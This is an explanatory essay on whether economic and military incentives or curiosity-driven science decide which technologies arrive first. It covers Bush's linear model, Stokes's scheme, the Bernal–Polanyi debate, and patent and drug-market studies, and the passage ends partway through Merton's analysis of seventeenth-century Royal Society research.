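# Need-driven and curiosity-driven research: how economic and military incentives shape which technologies come first

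## What need-driven and curiosity-driven research are

People do need-driven research because someone expects a practical gain from the result, such as a profit, a military advantage or relief from a disease. In curiosity-driven research, investigators choose questions for the understanding they promise, with no particular use in mind. Scientists, economists and historians have long disagreed about which motive matters more for new technology. Some argue that effort goes where people expect money, power or security, so incentives largely settle which technologies come first. Others argue that the decisive knowledge often came from people who were only curious, and that demand cannot produce technologies that rely on science nobody yet understands.

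These views correspond to two terms from economics, demand-pull and technology-push. Demand-pull is the claim that the size of the market or need for a result determines how much inventive effort it attracts. Technology-push is the claim that new knowledge determines what people invent, and that they find the uses afterwards.

### Motive, funder and use

You cannot tell whether research is need-driven or curiosity-driven just by watching a scientist work. The Belfer Center's *From Science Policy to Research Policy*, a chapter on what governments should pay for, describes a scientist who tests a steel pipe for leaks. He may need the pipe to measure a tiny effect that relativity predicts, though the test looks like routine applied work. Another scientist, who extends the quantum theory of collisions between electrons and atoms, may want her results to help engineers working on fusion energy,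 even though she looks like a pure theorist.

So one has to ask at least three things about a project: why the researcher chose the question, what the funder hoped to get, and what people eventually did with the answer. Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, describes a project for which the three answers differ. Early in the twentieth century, Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that his employer, General Electric, was making. No scientist had seen such surfaces before industry produced them. Langmuir was driven largely by curiosity, while General Electric funded the work with its business in mind. The work both earned Langmuir a Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of these surfaces and laid the basis for patents that secured General Electric's market position for years.

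Research can also end up serving people other than its funder. Robert Kahn developed the Internet Protocol, a set of rules for connecting computer networks, at the US defence research agency. The military funded the work, but much of the benefit went to civilians and companies. According to the Belfer Center, nobody imagined at the time that investors would put billions of dollars into services on the World Wide Web within a few years.

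Incentives depend on the perceived gain, which is what the person or body paying for research expects to get if it succeeds. This can differ from what society would get, and it can be wrong, but a funder has only this expectation to base a decision on.

### The linear model and Bush's report

The best-known account of how the two kinds of research fit together is the linear model of innovation. Basic research comes first, applied research builds on it, development turns the result into a working product or process, and production and spread follow. "Basic" here means roughly the same as "curiosity-driven" above. The model is a technology-push theory because innovation starts with knowledge that nobody requested.

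Most people associate the model with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the American office for wartime research. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him what the government could do to aid research in future. Bush (1945) answered in *Science, the Endless Frontier* that the state should pay for more basic research, which he described as "performed without thought of practical ends". He called it "scientific capital" and the pacemaker of technological progress (full text reissued by the US National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023).

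Bush's argument was roughly that new products depend on new principles, which come from basic research. Nobody can predict what a given investigation will yield, but some will certainly prove useful. Firms are poorly suited to this research because they work under commercial pressure and towards goals they have already set. They will eagerly apply new knowledge because it is profitable, but they will not produce enough of it. Bush concluded that the government must fund basic research, which he estimated would cost about $10 million in the first year and perhaps $50 million a year after five years.

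Bush used spending figures to show the imbalance. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending rose from $116 million to $240 million in industry and from $24 million to $69 million in government, nearly all of it for applied work. It rose from $20 million to $31 million at colleges and universities and fell from $5.2 million to $4.5 million at endowed research institutes. Bush wrote that industry and government together outspent the universities and institutes by six to one in 1930 and nearly ten to one in 1940, though his own numbers give ratios of about 5.6 and 8.7. His argument also required industry to be running short of basic knowledge, which these figures don't show.

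Historians disagree about how much of the linear model came from Bush. Godin (2009), in *The Making of Science, Technology…*, found only a rudiment of it in the 1945 report. Bush asserted that basic research leads to economic progress, but never set out a sequence of stages or a mechanism. In Godin's account, scientists and industrialists linked basic to applied research from the start of the century, others added "development" from 1934 onwards, and business schools and economists added production and diffusion from the 1950s. *The End of the Line* (Issues in Science and Technology), drawing on the historian Ronald Kline, notes that American engineering societies were already promoting the idea in the 1920s and 1930s. The historian David Edgerton goes further, arguing that the model hardly exists outside the writings of its critics. Godin disagrees, and thinks it survived decades of criticism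 because governments count research spending under its headings and rival models had no statistics of their own.

The White House science office recently invoked the model in a report called *Science: A New Golden Age* while rejecting it as a theory. *Science: A Long Wave*, an essay from the science policy centre CSPO, calls this surprising.

Bush wrote that a nation relying on others for basic knowledge would be slow in its industrial progress. But in the same report he observed that nineteenth-century Americans had built their industry largely on European discoveries, and Stokes added that Japan later did much the same with Western science. Because knowledge crosses borders, basic research may well determine how fast industry progresses in the world as a whole without determining how fast it progresses in the country that funds the research.

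### Stokes's scheme and the case of Pasteur

Stokes, a political scientist, classified research by asking two separate yes-or-no questions: does the researcher seek fundamental understanding, and does the researcher have a use in mind? He thought the deeper mistake was to put basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line, because that implies that more interest in use means less interest in understanding.

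| | No use in mind | A use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research: Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Use-inspired basic research: Louis Pasteur on microbes |
| Does not seek it | Stokes left this cell unnamed, but noted that it is not empty | Pure applied research: Thomas Edison on electric lighting |

Pasteur began as a pure scientist, working on a puzzle about crystals. Later he studied why milk, wine and vinegar go bad, and he worked on rabies, chicken cholera, anthrax in farm animals and silkworm diseases. By Stokes's account, all his later studies were applied, and through them he laid out a new branch of science. On the old line from pure to applied research, he would belong at both ends. Placing him in the middle would also be wrong, because it would suggest a half-hearted interest in each.

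A strictly practical aim can lead a researcher to miss a scientific discovery. While heating a filament in a vacuum, Edison noticed an odd effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to the light bulb. Stokes repeats a remark by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had investigated the effect.

Stokes also argued that knowledge flows both ways between science and technology. He thought the two were loosely coupled, each sometimes advancing alone and sometimes helping the other advance. His example of technology giving science something new to explain is Langmuir's work on surfaces. A project can also be both need-driven and curiosity-driven, as Pasteur's were, which complicates any attempt to credit discoveries to one or the other.

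### Bernal and Polanyi on planning science

If needs can inspire good science, a government might try to direct science toward the most important ones. J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, made the classic case for doing so. In his essay *The Social Function of Science* (1938), which preceded his book of the same name, he argued that hunger, war and most disease persisted because of outdated political and economic systems. He saw no remaining technical reason for anyone to go without food or do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day. He thought other evils, including diseases that then looked incurable, would probably yield to a serious and well-funded scientific effort. He wrote that denying such research money was one step removed from starving people. In the book's preface, quoted in Tyabji's *Science or Society?* (1999), Bernal called the frustration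 of science "a very bitter thing".

He objected to who chose the goals of research. He admired the way scientists already cooperated, where "Not orders, but advice, determine action", and did not want them under military discipline. He also expected science to bring radical changes that nobody could predict. A decade later, a reviewer in The Spectator (1949) summed up his view that under modern conditions research can be free and efficient only with some degree of central, democratic planning.

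Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, thought this impossible. He had visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and come back appalled by the attempts to direct research there. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the mature version of his argument. It compares scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each takes a share of the pieces and works alone, hardly anything fits. They work fastest in sight of one another, because each person can see the pieces others place and decide what to try next. Nobody knows the final picture, and whoever is working on a patch can best judge the next step there. Polanyi argued that a central director would reduce the group's ability to that of one person. He compared this way of working to a market, with published results guiding scientists as prices guide buyers and sellers.

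Polanyi also argued that even a planner who could foresee a discovery could not foresee its uses. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were on the BBC panel programme *Brains Trust* when they were asked what technical uses Einstein's relativity might have. Neither could think of any. Months later the atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi concluded that you can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but "cannot shape it."

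The bomb only partly supports Polanyi's argument, because demand contributed very little to the early discoveries but a great deal to turning them into a weapon. Nobody in 1905 could have planned relativity with weapons in view, and Polanyi noted that a dozen or more other major discoveries had to be made before a bomb was possible. But once physicists had found nuclear fission in 1938, a government that badly wanted a bomb got one in under seven years.

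Polanyi's other main example is weaker. In 1945 the committee that distributed state money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped with the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial, and the universities seem to have ignored the exercise. He took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the spontaneous growth of science, but the exercise tested only a list of recommendations, not a planner with a large budget.

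Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, also finds gaps in the reasoning. The jigsaw shows at most that direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. Polanyi also took for granted a sharp division between pure science, which he wanted left alone, and applied science, which he was content to let society direct. Pasteur is hard to place on either side. More important for the question of incentives, Fehér points out that Polanyi attacked deliberate central direction and did not deny that economic and military needs might influence science diffusely. So Polanyi could be right about planners even if incentives steer much of what scientists do. The physicist Harvey Brooks, cited in *Science Policy and Its Myths*, thought it pointless to ask whether science can be planned, because people already plan it implicitly through other decisions.

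### From expected gain to date of arrival

Bernal and Polanyi were arguing about what governments ought to do, but their argument rested on a factual claim, that incentives decide which technologies come first. According to this claim, a perceived gain attracts money and the time of skilled people, this effort produces results, and the results determine when the technology first works. Each of these three links could fail while the other two hold.

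Expected gain does not explain research effort if large expected gains attract little work, perhaps because the people in need cannot pay or the developer could not keep enough of the benefit. It also does not explain effort if people work hard on things from which no funder expected anything practical. A correlation between expected gain and effort is weak evidence that gain drives effort, since money may flow to a field because a discovery has just made it promising. In that case the discovery created the expectation of gain, and technology-push is the better description.

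Effort might also fail to produce results. The informative cases are those where funding changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the science looked, such as a war or a change in the law. If a field's budget doubled for such a reason and its output stayed flat, that would be evidence against the second link, from effort to results. Long, expensive programmes that failed also count against it, although a defender can always reply that the problem needed even more money.

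More findings in a field may not make a technology arrive sooner. Researchers in a heavily funded field can produce many findings and still wait decades for one missing piece, which may come from people working on something else. If several groups with very different budgets reach the same invention at about the same time, its timing probably depended on the general state of knowledge rather than on funding.

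Showing that funding changed the order of arrival, meaning the sequence in which a set of technologies first works, takes still more evidence. Funding might bring every technology forward by ten years without changing the order, which changes only if one technology overtakes another. Predictions about order, such as the computer scientist Keith Wiley's argument that computer-based minds will precede interstellar travel, therefore depend on how far apart the technologies are in development as well as on who funds them.

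### Three technologies to compare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Armies and almost any employer might buy it. Development costs billions of dollars, but a company can recover some of that along the way by selling systems that fall well short of AGI.

Mind uploading means running a particular person's mind on a computer. The usual proposed method is whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a brain. It would probably start from a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and nobody has a firm estimate of what the whole process would cost. The obvious customers are people who hope to outlive their bodies, but they can't buy anything until the entire process works. In the meantime, brain maps and partial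 simulations are useful mostly to neuroscientists and medical researchers, who want them for other purposes.

Interstellar travel means sending a craft, with or without people, on a planned mission to another star. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away. An uncrewed probe moving at a fifth of the speed of light, far faster than any craft yet built, would take about 21 years to arrive, and its first signal from there would take four more to reach Earth. A ship carrying people would have to be vastly heavier and would probably take much longer. The sponsor would pay nearly all the cost before launch, and a probe would return scientific knowledge, which is hard to sell.

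These differences in buyers, costs and waiting times make the comparison useful, because if incentives matter as much as the first view supposes, their effect should show up here. But the three also differ in difficulty. If AGI arrives first, the reason could be the money behind it, or it could be the physics of starflight and the complexity of the brain, and the order of arrival alone is not enough to decide between these explanations. Better evidence comes from how progress within each field changed when funding rose or fell while the underlying problem stayed the same.

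## How expected profit steers invention

### Schmookler's patent counts

The effect of expected gain on effort is easiest to study in business, where the gain is money and the patent office keeps a dated record of inventions. The American economist Jacob Schmookler was the first to use that record to show that invention responds to demand. His *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) reported on the American railroad, farming, papermaking and petroleum refining industries.

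His best data were for railroads. He counted the patents issued each year on railroad equipment and structures and compared them with railroad investment and with railroad share prices, which he took as a sign of expected profit. All three rose and fell together in long waves for about a century. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and then all three declined as road transport took the railroads' business. Patents generally turned up or down one to three years after investment did. Since the patent office took a year or two to grant a patent, inventors were probably working at about the same time as the railroads were spending.

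Schmookler doubted that the inventions had caused the investment. If each wave of invention had set off the next wave of investment, investment should have peaked in the 1920s, but it did not. He also looked at about 250 of the most important railroad inventions, which did not consistently come before the investment, even though he settled doubtful dates in their favour. Growth in the railroads' output and workforce did tend to come first, usually by some years. He concluded that investment induced invention, or that the same outside forces drove both.

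His explanation was that an improvement costs about the same to invent whether the industry is buying ten locomotives or a thousand, but earns far more if it is buying a thousand. An independent inventor with several half-finished ideas will therefore finish the one that is likely to sell. Companies also often set their research budgets at a fixed percentage of sales, so invention would correlate somewhat with sales even if nobody judged the prospects of individual projects.

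Schmookler also asked what had prompted about 1,000 important inventions in the four industries. He found no recorded reason for most of them. Where there was one, it was nearly always an industrial problem, and a scientific discovery was the direct stimulus in only one or two cases. He compared science to "a book on a reference shelf", which inventors consult when they need it, but they can only use science that already exists. Schmookler accepted that science may have made many of these inventions possible, and that the pioneering inventions that create an industry must come before any investment in it. His evidence therefore covers improvements to existing industries, and is of limited use in explaining which new technologies come first.

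The pattern was less clear in the other industries. Petroleum patents grew in two waves, one with demand for lamp oil and another with demand for petrol. In farming, patents fell after about 1915 while investment in machinery kept rising unevenly. Schmookler thought major inventions might have driven investment in papermaking.

### Scherer's re-test

In his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth*, Schmookler argued, in the words of one chapter title, that "the amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". He compared industries by counting patents on the capital goods (machinery and other production equipment) that each would use. In comparisons of up to 23 industries, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents.

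Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, pointed out that this sample held only 6 to 8 percent of American patents and had too many old industries, such as clothing and timber. He built a broader sample from 15,112 patents issued to 443 large corporations in 1976 and 1977. Four technically trained students read every patent and recorded which of 245 manufacturing industries it came from and which would use it.

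The link was still there, but it was weaker. Investment accounted for 54 percent of the variation in capital-goods patents, while for industrial materials, such as new chemicals, the best measure of demand accounted for only about 20 percent. The relationship was also less than proportional. By one of Scherer's estimates, an industry with twice the investment had about 60 percent more capital-goods patents. Scherer concluded that Schmookler had picked the kind of invention best suited to showing the influence of demand.

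Scherer then sorted the patents by the industry that had produced them. The companies' sales alone accounted for 24 percent of the variation in patenting. He had already grouped the industries by how rich he judged their technical knowledge to be, and sales and those groups together accounted for 81 percent. An extra dollar of sales was associated with seven or eight times as many patents in organic chemicals and electronics as in mechanical industries. So demand may have a lot to do with which customers inventors serve, while the state of knowledge has more to do with which industries can invent much.

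Nelson took part in the conference where Schmookler presented his railroad results, and looked back on it fifty years later in *Some Features of Research by Economists on Technological Change* (Nelson, 2012). He considered it "amply confirmed" that perceived profit motivates and directs inventive effort. But he wrote that scholars were still struggling to explain why some industries advance so much faster than others. He suspected that the strength of the underlying science was one important reason.

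### What a firm weighs

A simple formula brings these influences together. A firm will work on a project if

p × V × M − C > 0

Here p is the chance of success, V is the profit per buyer, M is the number of buyers and C is the cost of the research. V includes only the profit the firm can keep, and profit that arrives decades later counts for less.

Suppose a firm could spend $12 million to develop a better pump, with a 20 percent chance of success. If it succeeded, it would make $50 on each of a million buyers. The expected profit before development costs is 0.2 × $50 × 1 million, or $10 million. The firm would expect to lose $2 million, so it doesn't start the project. If the number of buyers doubles, the expected profit before development costs rises to $20 million, and the firm would expect to make $8 million. It now starts work, even though its engineers have learned nothing new. In any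 industry, some projects will be just short of worthwhile, so a growing market will lead firms to start some of them.

Now suppose there are 100 million buyers, but the chance of success is one in 10,000 because nobody understands the underlying science. The expected profit before costs is only $500,000. Doubling the number of buyers would add another $500,000, and the firm would need 2.4 billion buyers to break even. But if a discovery elsewhere raises the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected profit before costs rises to $1 billion. Firms would rush to invest, even though demand had not changed.

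Nathan Rosenberg raised roughly this objection against Schmookler in 1974, arguing that people had wanted many inventions for centuries without getting them. Demand for better navigation in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries helped produce it. People in the same period badly wanted better medicine too, but mostly had to wait until the nineteenth century, when scientists began to understand bacteria. Demand that stays the same for centuries can't explain why the remedy arrives in one decade rather than another.

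Schmookler's partial answer was that inventors could adapt rich bodies of knowledge, such as chemistry and electronics, to the needs of many industries, so demand decided where they applied that knowledge. This explanation works well when there are several ways to meet a need. A textile mill, for example, might cut its costs with a new dye, a faster loom or a better motor. The explanation works less well for something like a vaccine against a particular disease, where one missing piece of knowledge can block every route.

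Other researchers tried to show the power of demand by studying individual innovations inside firms, and people often cited their results in debates about government policy. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and judged many of their findings invalid. They objected mainly that most of the studies defined "demand" far too broadly. In economics, demand means how much of something people will buy at each price. A need is a much looser idea, and someone can find one behind almost any invention after the fact.

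Mowery and Rosenberg also objected to how researchers had chosen their cases. A study that looks only at successful innovations will always find willing buyers, because the innovations would not have succeeded without them. To show that demand made the difference, researchers would also need cases where buyers were just as willing but no successful innovation resulted. Some of the studies were about how existing products spread. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary, but thought that researchers had neglected the supply of knowledge. Their criticism applies less to Schmookler's main results, since he measured demand in dollars of investment.

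Expected profit is also harder to estimate for very new products. In *On User Needs and Need Determination*, Teubal and Twiss (1979) noted that an innovation usually comes before its market, so inventors must respond to needs too vague for a demand curve to express. A firm improving locomotives can look at last year's orders, but the first firm to build something new has no such figures. It has to guess M in the formula and may badly misjudge the gain.

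### Ageing patients and new drugs

It is hard to test whether bigger markets cause more invention, because good products enlarge their own markets. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using the ageing of the American population. The baby boomers were mostly under 30 in the 1970s and between 30 and 60 in the 1980s and 1990s. As they aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people use, and new drugs did very little to cause this shift.

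Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from the 1990s to work out how spending on each category varied with age. From this they calculated how each market would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if nothing but the size and income of each age group had changed. They compared these changes with the number of drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved in each category.

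When a market grew by 1 percent on this measure, about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs entered it. The increase was 4 to 6 percent for drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold in the United States before. These effects look too large, which Acemoglu and Linn attributed to their measure. It assumed that people of a given age kept using drugs at the same rate, but actual use grew by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth on the measure. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to the actual market.

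Acemoglu and Linn acknowledged that the conversion brings back some of the original problem, since people may have used more drugs partly because companies had introduced more and better ones. They estimated that a market that grew by 2.5 percent should attract about one more drug. As a rough check on whether this was plausible, they compared the revenue from that growth, about $1.5 billion over fifteen years for an average category, with the cost of bringing a new drug to market, around $800 million.

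The result held up when they controlled for public research funding and for earlier trends in approvals. But when they left out antibiotics, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 1.7 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

Companies also seem to have looked ahead. Approvals of drugs with new ingredients tracked the market's size five years later somewhat more closely than its size at the time of approval. Because a drug can take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, companies may have been responding to changes 10 to 20 years away. But population ageing is unusually easy to forecast, and firms can rarely see changes in other markets so far ahead.

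Acemoglu and Linn stressed that their estimates are about how companies divide research among diseases, and that the effect of the whole drug market on total research could be quite different. How companies divide research is more relevant than the total to the order in which technologies arrive.

Clinical trials are a more direct measure of companies' effort than approvals, which measure results. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study in which the economist Amy Finkelstein examined three American policy changes that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. One was a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Companies responded by starting significantly more trials of new vaccines against the six diseases.

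More buyers do not always have this effect. In *Which Markets Don't Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?*, Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern found no sign that companies did more research after American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One possible reason is that Medicaid pays low prices for drugs, so V in the formula was small even though M rose.

Medicare Part D enlarged the market for prescription drugs by insuring older Americans for them, which makes it possible to test whether expected profit also affects earlier stages of research. According to the working paper *Market Size and Research*, the larger market had no causal effect on biomedical research in the following decade, though there was limited evidence of a response from company scientists doing applied research. A bigger market may therefore draw companies towards drugs they already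 know how to develop without doing much to produce the discoveries that later drugs will need. Ten years may also be too short for an effect on research to appear.

### Expensive inputs and the American Civil War

Profit can also come from cutting costs. In 1932 the British economist John Hicks proposed that when an input such as labour becomes more expensive relative to others, people will look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A machine that saves a factory 1,000 tons of coal a year is worth $50,000 a year when coal costs $50 a ton and $100,000 a year when coal costs $100.

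Scherer looked for this effect in wages, but industries where hourly pay had risen fastest between 1968 and 1973 did not attract more capital-goods patents. The test was crude because he counted all inventions in production equipment, whether or not they saved labour.

Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the drug study, later generalised the idea as directed technical change. He described two opposing forces. The price effect is close to Hicks's idea. When an input is scarce, the goods made from it are expensive, so inventions that help make those goods are worth more. The market size effect favours plentiful inputs, because more people will use an invention that works with them.

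Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, applied this theory to cotton. In the version he used, the value W of a new machine design is

W = β × g^(1/α) × Z / r

where Z is the quantity of the input, g is the price of the goods made from it, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. Suppose α is one half, so that the price counts squared, and the supply of the input doubles. If the price of the goods falls by 10 percent, the value of the design is multiplied by 2 × 0.9², or 1.62, and inventors have more reason to work with the plentiful input. If the price falls by 40 percent, the value is multiplied by 2 × 0.6², or 0.72, and they have less.

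The outcome depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the relative quantities people use when relative prices change by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above one, the market size effect is stronger. If it is above two, the new technology can increase demand for the plentiful input enough to raise its relative price above the original level.

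The American Civil War was an unusually good test. In 1860 the American South provided 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. After the war began in 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. Output in the British cotton industry dropped by as much as half, and the mills turned to Indian cotton, which their machines handled badly. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, and the gins designed to remove seeds from American cotton tended to cut the fibres. Indian cotton also arrived dirty, partly because middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier.

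Hanlon compared patents on 19 cotton technologies with patents on three kinds of machine that dealt with these problems: gins, machines for opening and beating raw cotton, and carding machines that removed dirt. Before the war, these three accounted for about 4 to 6 percent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back to 6 percent by 1867.

The patents led to real machines. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, went through four gin designs in four years. By Hanlon's calculation, the waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30 percent between 1862 and 1868. As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price dropped at first, as expected. The relative price began to recover in late 1862 and then stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively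 plentiful, but those supplies were too small to interest many inventors, and their relative prices stayed low.

This is strong evidence because the war had nothing to do with the state of textile engineering and took the industry by surprise, and the British government barely intervened. But the mills faced mechanical problems that British engineers were already good at solving, so p in the formula was high before the war began. The case shows how quickly demand can redirect inventors towards a problem within their reach, but we can learn little from it about problems beyond their reach.

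Something similar happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Clancy, in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, describes a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who searched American patent applications for terms such as "telework" and "video chat". The share of applications related to remote work jumped. Video calls already worked well, so inventors could build on existing technology.

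### Energy prices

Energy gives a longer record, because oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s after decades of relative stability. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors. Better knowledge also had a strong positive effect, and leaving it out distorted his results. The study therefore measures both parts of the formula, what a success would be worth and how likely one is.

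*The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1998) examines the efficiency of appliance models on sale and links one-quarter to one-half of the improvement over two decades to the rise in energy prices since 1973. Government efficiency standards also helped, but a sizeable part of the improvement seems to have been independent of both prices and standards. According to Acemoglu and Linn's summary of this research, the typical air conditioner sold at Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient, while in the 1980s its cost changed little and its efficiency improved a lot. Energy prices seem to have affected which kind of improvement engineers worked on.

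More recently, Dugoua and Gerarden studied which inventors respond to expected profit in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. They used changes in the price of natural gas, which competes with clean sources of electricity, because clean technologies are worth more when gas is expensive. They estimated that raising the gas price by the social cost of carbon, meaning the damage its emissions do, would increase clean-energy patents by roughly a third. Most of the increase would come from people already inventing in the field, and new inventors would contribute a smaller share of it than they usually do of clean patents. Higher expected profits may therefore do little at first to increase invention in a field with few trained people, even if the eventual market is large.

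### Measuring push and pull together

Most of these studies were designed to detect demand-pull. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2021) looked for both pull and push in the same data. She followed 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 at five-year intervals and linked them in two networks, one based on purchases of goods between industries and the other on citations between their patents.

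She tested for pull by checking whether an industry produced more patents after its own or its customers' sales grew. She tested for push by checking whether an industry's sales grew after its patents became more important to other industries, or after the industries whose patents it built on became more inventive. She also checked whether inventiveness in those source industries led to more patents in the industry itself.

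Hötte found evidence that technology pushed markets to grow, but none that growing markets pulled in more patents. When an industry's patents became 1 percent more central to the citation network, its market was about 0.1 percent larger five years later. A 1 percent increase in the patents of the industries it drew on went with a market about 2.6 percent larger. She warned that this second measure varied very little, so the size of its effect should be interpreted with caution. Industries that already had many patents also tended to pull further ahead, as 1 percent more patents in one period went with about 1.05 percent more in the next.

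Differences in method may explain why this result seems to contradict the drug and cotton studies. Hötte measured demand by past sales, while firms act on the sales they expect. A firm that expects a market to grow may get its patent before sales rise, and her test would then miss the effect of demand. Scherer suspected that inventors anticipate demand, because patents in his data tracked current investment more closely than earlier investment. Hötte's five-year steps could also hide a quick response like the one in cotton. She also had no equivalent of the ageing population or the naval blockade, which changed demand for reasons unconnected with technology.

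Her data also cover only manufacturing in one country, and she notes that patents measure radical inventions better than they measure the spread and use of technology. Her results are therefore a good reason to doubt that growing sales generally lead to new inventions, but they don't overturn the evidence from cases where demand changed suddenly or predictably.

Earlier research that Hötte reviews is just as divided. In 1995 Geroski and Walters found that manufacturing output affected innovation but found no effect in the other direction. In 1988 Jaffe could not separate the effects of push and pull on productivity growth. Walsh's 1984 study of the chemical industry suggests one way both explanations could be right. Radical breakthroughs created growing markets, whose demand then led firms to make smaller improvements.

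## How war and the needs of the state steer research

### Newton, ships and guns

People hope to profit from research, but governments also want it to help them win wars, navigate the oceans and keep up with their rivals. In 1931 Boris Hessen, a Soviet physicist, told a congress of historians in London that economic and military needs had shaped even Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687), which set out the laws of motion and gravity. Freudenthal and McLaughlin (2009) reprint his paper with their own essay on it, *Classical Marxist Historiography of Science*.

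Hessen began with the economy of the period, focusing on transport, mining and war. An average ship could carry up to 600 tons, while the largest ox-drawn carts could barely carry two, so merchants wanted bigger and faster ships and a reliable way to find their position at sea. Mine owners were digging deeper and had to pump out water and bring in air. Armies needed metal and better guns, and in 1652 Oliver Cromwell asked for more than 1,800 guns. Hessen worked out which branch of physics each problem required, then looked for it in Newton's work.

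| Practical problem | Physics it calls for | Where Newton treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing ships, canals, locks and pumps | How fluids press, flow and support floating bodies | Book 2 |
| Predicting where a cannonball will land | How gravity and air resistance act on a moving body | Books 1 and 2 |
| Finding longitude and predicting tides | The moon's motion, gravity and pendulum clocks | Books 2 and 3 |

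He found what he called a complete overlap. He also quoted a 1669 letter in which Newton asked a friend touring Europe to find out how sailors steered, how engineers built fortresses, how miners got metal from ore and whether clocks were any use for finding longitude.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because mechanics is so general that almost any thorough book on it would match the list. Mowery and Rosenberg's complaint about later studies of innovation also applies here, since one can find a need behind nearly anything after the fact. Newton's immediate reason for writing was also fairly remote from trade. In 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley asked him what path a planet would follow if the sun's pull weakened with the square of the distance.

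The historian G. N. Clark replied to Hessen in 1937 that economic life, war, medicine, the arts and religion had influenced science from outside, but that the disinterested desire to know was a separate motive. Freudenthal and McLaughlin think this misses Hessen's point. In their reading, he was explaining what scientists were able to study, whatever their motives. Seventeenth-century workshops, mines and arsenals were full of pumps, pulleys and guns, so there was plenty for the science of mechanics to study. The science of heat and work developed later because there were no heat engines to examine yet. Stokes gives a similar example in Langmuir, who could study certain surfaces only because industry had made them.

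Scientists of the time had contact with practical work. Richard Westfall, a biographer of Newton who was not a follower of Hessen, found in 1993 that about three-quarters of the scientific community had taken part in some technological enterprise, which was more than he had expected.

In *The Socio-political Roots of Boris Hessen*, Graham points out that Hessen had spent the months before the paper defending Einstein's relativity from Marxist ideologists, and thinks he wrote it partly to protect himself and relativity. Freudenthal and McLaughlin answer that Hessen had researched the subject for years and had a 700-page textbook on it in proof when he was arrested in 1936. His political troubles may explain the paper's tone, but they don't affect whether he was right about Newton.

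Longitude is probably the best of Hessen's cases, because the state openly paid for a solution. Charles II founded the Greenwich observatory in 1675 to improve navigation, and Parliament offered a large prize in 1714. Newton advised on the prize, but his theory of the moon was not accurate enough to guide ships. Sailors got workable methods only in the 1760s, from John Harrison's clocks and better tables of the moon's position. The expected gain drew people to the problem, but they took nearly a century to solve it.

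### Merton's count and Hall's reply

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, tried to measure what Hessen had only illustrated. His *Science, Technology and Society in Seventeenth-Century England* (1938) examined why scientists chose some problems over others. *The Three Merton Theses* (Enebakk, 2007) describes how Merton analysed about 2,000 articles published in the Royal Society's journal between 1665 and 1702. Four chapters of Merton's book covered economic and military influences. He later estimated that nine out of ten discussions of the book ignored these chapters and concentrated on his other argument, about Puritanism.

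His best-known figures come from the minutes of the Royal Society's meetings in 1661, 1662, 1686 and 1687. He counted a project as directly related to a practical need if the researcher mentioned the connection, or if the discussion showed that people had a use in mind. He counted it as indirectly related if it was clearly relevant to a current need but the researcher had not made the connection.

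Merton classed 41.3 percent of the projects as pure science. Another 28.5 percent were indirectly related to practical needs: 17.5 percent to mining, 7.4 percent to shipping and 3.6 percent to military technology. The remaining projects, about 30 percent, were directly related to such needs. He therefore concluded that practical needs had influenced between 30 and 60 percent of the research.

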